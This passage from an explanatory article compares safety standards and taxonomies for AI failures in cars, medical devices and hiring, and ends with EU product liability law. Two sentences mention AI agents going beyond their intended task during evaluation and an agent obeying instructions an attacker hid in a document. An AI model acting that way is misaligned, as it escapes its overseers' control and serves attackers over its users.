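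PAS 8800 also contains a causal model, which traces an error in an AI system back to a class of root cause. Engineers use it to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk. A separate classification sorts errors by their effect on safety. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a trivial coding mistake can do more harm than a serious gap in the training data.

PAS 8800 also fills a gap between the older standards by covering AI that doesn't need awareness of the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve the engine's performance. ISO 21448 applies only to functions that do need that awareness, such as emergency braking. PAS 8800 also has a chapter on how far engineers can trust their training frameworks, which would be relevant to bugs like the ones in Keras. ISO already lists PAS 8800 as due for revision, so a carmaker should record which edition its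 assurance case follows.

### How much of a model existing methods can cover

For industry in general, the main guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469. (The IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.) It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers know how to assure it:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
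- Class II: existing standards cover part of the job, and engineers can identify extra methods for the rest.
- Class III: existing standards don't work, and nobody knows of other methods that would reduce the risk enough.

Under TR 5469, parts of the same neural network can belong to different classes. The C++ libraries that run it are in Class I because they are ordinary code that engineers can review under existing standards. The trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. In effect, TR 5469 separates the part engineers check for code defects from the part that needs other evidence.

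TR 5469 also grades how the system uses the AI. At level A1, the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-relevant system. At A2, it is part of such a system but makes no decisions, as when it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 are the same two cases for AI used only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI is separated enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Existing standards are sufficient at level D, whatever the class of technology. At every other level, a Class III system has no known route to approval, and the AI may learn only during development, not while in use.

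So the choice between levels C and D can matter a lot. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen spreads. Its designers put it at level D because a separate, conventional system handles emergency shutdowns. But if operators don't ventilate a room because of a wrong prediction, the shutdown system may have to act more often, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, in which case the designers would also have to show that their model isn't in Class III.

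TR 5469 is only guidance. ISO and the IEC are writing a technical specification to go with it, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper, from October, still describes the specification as a committee draft. Companies therefore can't yet claim to comply with a finished version.

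### NIST's list of differences from ordinary software

In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its Appendix B lists 14 risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software.

Two of the four failure modes, bias and drift, appear by name in the appendix. A system's data may not represent the context in which people use it, and harmful bias can make the system less trustworthy. Drift may mean that a system needs maintenance more often. The appendix also covers the test oracle problem, since the "ground truth" may not exist or be available. Hallucination and overconfidence about unfamiliar inputs are not named, although a separate list of problems that older frameworks can't handle includes the risks of generative AI.

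Some of the other items, such as privacy risks from combining data and the environmental impact of computing, aren't failure modes. The appendix is therefore a poor set of categories for an incident database, though it is a good checklist for a team that has only assured ordinary software.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision may well change the item on environmental impact, but the instruction does not affect the technical points about drift or testing.

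### Approving some retraining in advance

In medicine, the distinction affects which changes a manufacturer can make to a device without a new FDA clearance. A bug fix that only returns the device to the specification the FDA cleared generally doesn't need one. Retraining is harder to treat as this kind of fix because it can change the device's answer for any patient.

Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers ask the FDA to approve some future changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan that the FDA reviews along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plan's three parts describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for the data, retraining, tests and release of the update, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how the manufacturer will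 limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its plan allows retraining twice a year on images from new scanners. Each new version has to find at least 90% of pneumonia cases overall and at least 87% in each sex. After one retraining, the overall figure rises from 91% to 93%, but the figure for women falls from 88% to 84%. The new version fails, so the company keeps the old one.

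Each run of this test needs new images, including enough from women. If only 60 come from women with pneumonia, the result for that group will typically vary by about 4 percentage points through chance alone, so the company could reject a good version or, worse, release a bad one.

These plans are useful mainly against drift that the manufacturer can foresee, such as a gradual change in scanners. They don't allow the manufacturer to turn a device for adults into one for children, because that would change its intended use. They also depend on up-to-date labels, because a test set labelled using an old definition of pneumonia will favour a model that is now wrong.

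### Do proposed categories sort by symptom or by cause?

Several recent proposals would give AI failures their own categories. One way to compare them is to check whether each puts two failures with the same symptom in different categories. Suppose two cars each fail to detect a cyclist, the first because a programmer mixed up two camera coordinates and the second because the training data had too few cyclists.

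*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) applies five categories to the models that cars use to perceive the road: generalisation (how well a model handles new inputs), efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. In its comparison of standards, ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO 21448, PAS 8800 and TR 5469 all cover generalisation.

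NIST is considering a different division for incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part of NIST's updated guidance would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A separate document would cover highly capable AI agents that go beyond their intended task during training or evaluation.

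Applied to the two cyclists, the schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Mixed-up coordinates | Too few cyclists in training | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 8800 | Systematic error | Output insufficiency | Mainly the cause |
| TR 5469 | Class I component | Class II or III component | Whether methods exist to assure it |
| Pavlitska et al. | No obvious category | Generalisation | The model's weakness |
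| NIST's planned incident guidance | Malfunction or unintended action | Malfunction or unintended action | Whether it is a security incident |

Only PAS 8800 and TR 5469 separate the two cases. An engineer using the five categories of Pavlitska et al. would probably record both as failures of generalisation if they hadn't found the coordinate mistake. The categories also differ in kind, since poor generalisation can make a car fail to detect a cyclist, while poor explainability mostly makes it harder to find out why the car failed.

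NIST's broad division is reasonable for its purpose, because responders usually don't know the cause in the first hour and have to stop the harm anyway. Anthropic, for example, needed weeks to find the three bugs that had made Claude worse. But some incidents would fit both parts. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and an AI agent follows them, the incident is both an attack and an unintended action.

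A company can use both kinds of category if it records the symptom on the first day and leaves the cause as "unknown" until somebody has evidence for it.

### SMIRK, an assurance case for pedestrian braking

Companies rarely publish complete assurance cases. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. AMLAS has six stages, and in each one the engineers have to support a claim:

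1. The case has a clear scope and fits into the safety work on the rest of the system.
2. The requirements for the model follow from the system's safety requirements and the conditions in which it will operate.
3. The data meet requirements that follow from those for the model.
4. The trained model meets its requirements on internal test data.
5. It also meets them on data that had no influence on the training.
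6. The whole system meets its safety requirements once the model is part of it.

The method produces 34 pieces of evidence. Borg and colleagues chose very simple operating conditions, and the safety case still turned out large.

The data evidence depends on keeping the development, internal test and final verification sets separate. All the images come from the simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that this particularly limits the value of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects somebody put into it, while a real street also has shop dummies, posters of people and coats on hangers, any of which could make a car brake when no pedestrian is there.

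Borg and colleagues also found the test results hard to interpret. A model like SMIRK's draws a box around each pedestrian, and testers compare it with the correct box:

overlap score = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

If the model's box covers exactly the upper half of the correct one, the score is 0.5. This counts as a miss if the pass mark is 0.6, even though the car has registered that somebody is there. If the pass mark is 0.4, it counts as a detection, but the position may be too inaccurate for deciding when to brake. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on a pass mark that has little to do with pedestrians' safety.

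Choosing between versions of the model involves a similar decision. Suppose that in a large test, version A misses 20 pedestrians and brakes 40 times when no one is there, while version B misses 30 and brakes needlessly 5 times. If both errors count equally, B is better, with a penalty of 35 against 60. If a missed pedestrian counts five times as much, A is better, with 140 against 155. Borg and colleagues stress that the whole team has to agree on this formula. It sets how much risk is acceptable, but could easily be left to whoever writes the training script.

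While it runs, SMIRK also relies on a detector for unfamiliar images. The team has to retest the detector whenever the model changes and decide what the car does after an alarm. If the car ignores the model's output, it may hit a pedestrian the model had correctly recognised, but if it brakes, it will stop suddenly at every false alarm. The detector also doesn't help when the model misses a pedestrian in an image that looks ordinary.

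Borg and colleagues claim to have shown enough evidence for the machine learning in SMIRK. That seems fair for a demonstration in a simulator, but several gaps would remain in a real car. The safety case covers only the machine-learning component, so the carmaker would need other evidence that the brake controller and the rest of the software have no serious code defects. It leaves out deliberate attacks, as ISO 21448 does. The models' outputs come without explanations, which makes it harder for an assessor to judge why the models passed. Above all, testing with more simulated pedestrians can't establish how often a real road will produce something that the simulator lacks.

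### Evidence, monitoring and repair for each kind of failure

A team that assures a system with a trained model needs a plan for code defects and for each failure mode. The following table combines the methods from the earlier experiments and investigations with a suggested owner:

| | Evidence before release | Detector in use | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code defect | Code review, regression tests, comparison with a reference program | Crash reports, error logs, continuous quality tests on the live system | Software engineers | Roll back or patch, add a regression test, and retrain if the defect affected training |
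| Bias | Paired audits with realistic prompts, error rates for each group | Selection and error rates among real applicants | The manager responsible for hiring decisions, with legal advice | Stop automatic rejections, check the labels and proxies, change the model and audit it again |
| Hallucination | Experts compare answers with sources and count omissions separately | Claim checks against the source, semantic entropy | The clinical safety lead | Withhold or correct the answer, warn anyone who relied on it, and look for the cause |
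| Drift | Tests on recent data, alarm limits, a plan for getting true outcomes | Monitors of inputs and outputs, regular samples of true outcomes | The team that operates the model | Rule out a software change, then recalibrate or retrain within any approved plan |
| Overconfidence about unfamiliar inputs | Tests with several kinds of unfamiliar input, repeated after each retraining | A detector for unfamiliar inputs, together with a confidence limit | The model's developers | Withhold the answer, pass the case to a person, and extend the training data |

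The owners will differ between companies, and a small firm might have two for the whole table. But it makes sense to assign responsibility for bias to someone with authority over hiring, because an engineer can't decide alone what "qualified" means. For the same reason, a clinician should decide which invented details are dangerous.

### Do separate categories leave gaps between teams?

One criticism of such a table is that a failure can fall between two rows. Suppose the software team checks that a program shrinks camera images to the right size, while the model's developers test their model on stored images that a different program has shrunk. Both tests pass, but nobody has tested the first program and the model together. The images in the car are slightly more blurred than the ones used to test the model, so it misses distant pedestrians.

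Otles and colleagues found this in practice with their live data feed. In the Uber case, a review of either the perception software alone or the rule that discarded earlier positions alone could easily have missed how dangerous the two were together.

Merging the categories wouldn't solve the problem that the criticism rightly identifies in how companies organise their work. A team that called the blurred pictures "a defect" would still have to find out which program caused them. It helps to make one person responsible for each hazard, such as "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian", from the first report until the repair works. That person can call in both teams. Tests of the complete system also help, which is why SMIRK's case has a sixth stage and PAS 8800 treats malfunctions and insufficiencies together.

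### Can "insufficiency" excuse poor engineering?

A second criticism is that the term "functional insufficiency" suggests that nobody is at fault. A company whose car fails to detect a woman with an umbrella can say that the software worked as designed and that no model is perfect. Both statements may be true even if the company never tested the car in the rain.

The standards give little support for accepting a risk because it didn't come from a coding mistake. ISO 21448 aims at the absence of unreasonable risk, whatever the cause, and an insufficiency that creates such a risk requires a design change. TR 5469 repeats an older definition of a systematic failure, as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can remove. A failure caused by a lack of umbrellas in the training data fits that definition quite well. The lack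 of any adequate method for a Class III model is a reason to keep the model out of the safety function rather than accept the risk.

The word can still become an excuse in a company's own records if a busy team applies it to every failure without a clearly reported fault, as Fu and colleagues had to. To prevent this, the company could require engineers, before using the word, to reproduce the wrong output on a reference build, name the triggering condition and estimate how often it occurs. They would then either change the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

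Some insufficiencies will pass this test because nobody could reasonably have found them earlier. In those cases the label is fair, and it points to better training data or another sensor as the remedy, since there is no faulty line of code to find.

### When the law calls a product defective

Courts use "defective" in a different sense from engineers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an injured person doesn't have to show that a line of code was wrong. The old picture and the missing umbrellas could both make the car defective.

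The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer can remain liable if a product becomes unsafe because of a software update, or because the manufacturer failed to supply an update that safety required, as long as the update was within its control. A company that lets a medical model drift could therefore be liable even if the model was good enough when it was sold.

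In most cases, manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence is narrower than "insufficiency" because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the problem, not on whether a cure existed. After years of published research on hallucination, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about it.

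The engineering distinction still matters in court because someone has to explain what happened. Judges can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective if the injured person shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that saved the failing input, the model version and its test results is much better placed to rebut that presumption.

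The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, among other things, but not for discrimination alone. A qualified applicant rejected by a biased model would have to rely on discrimination law instead.
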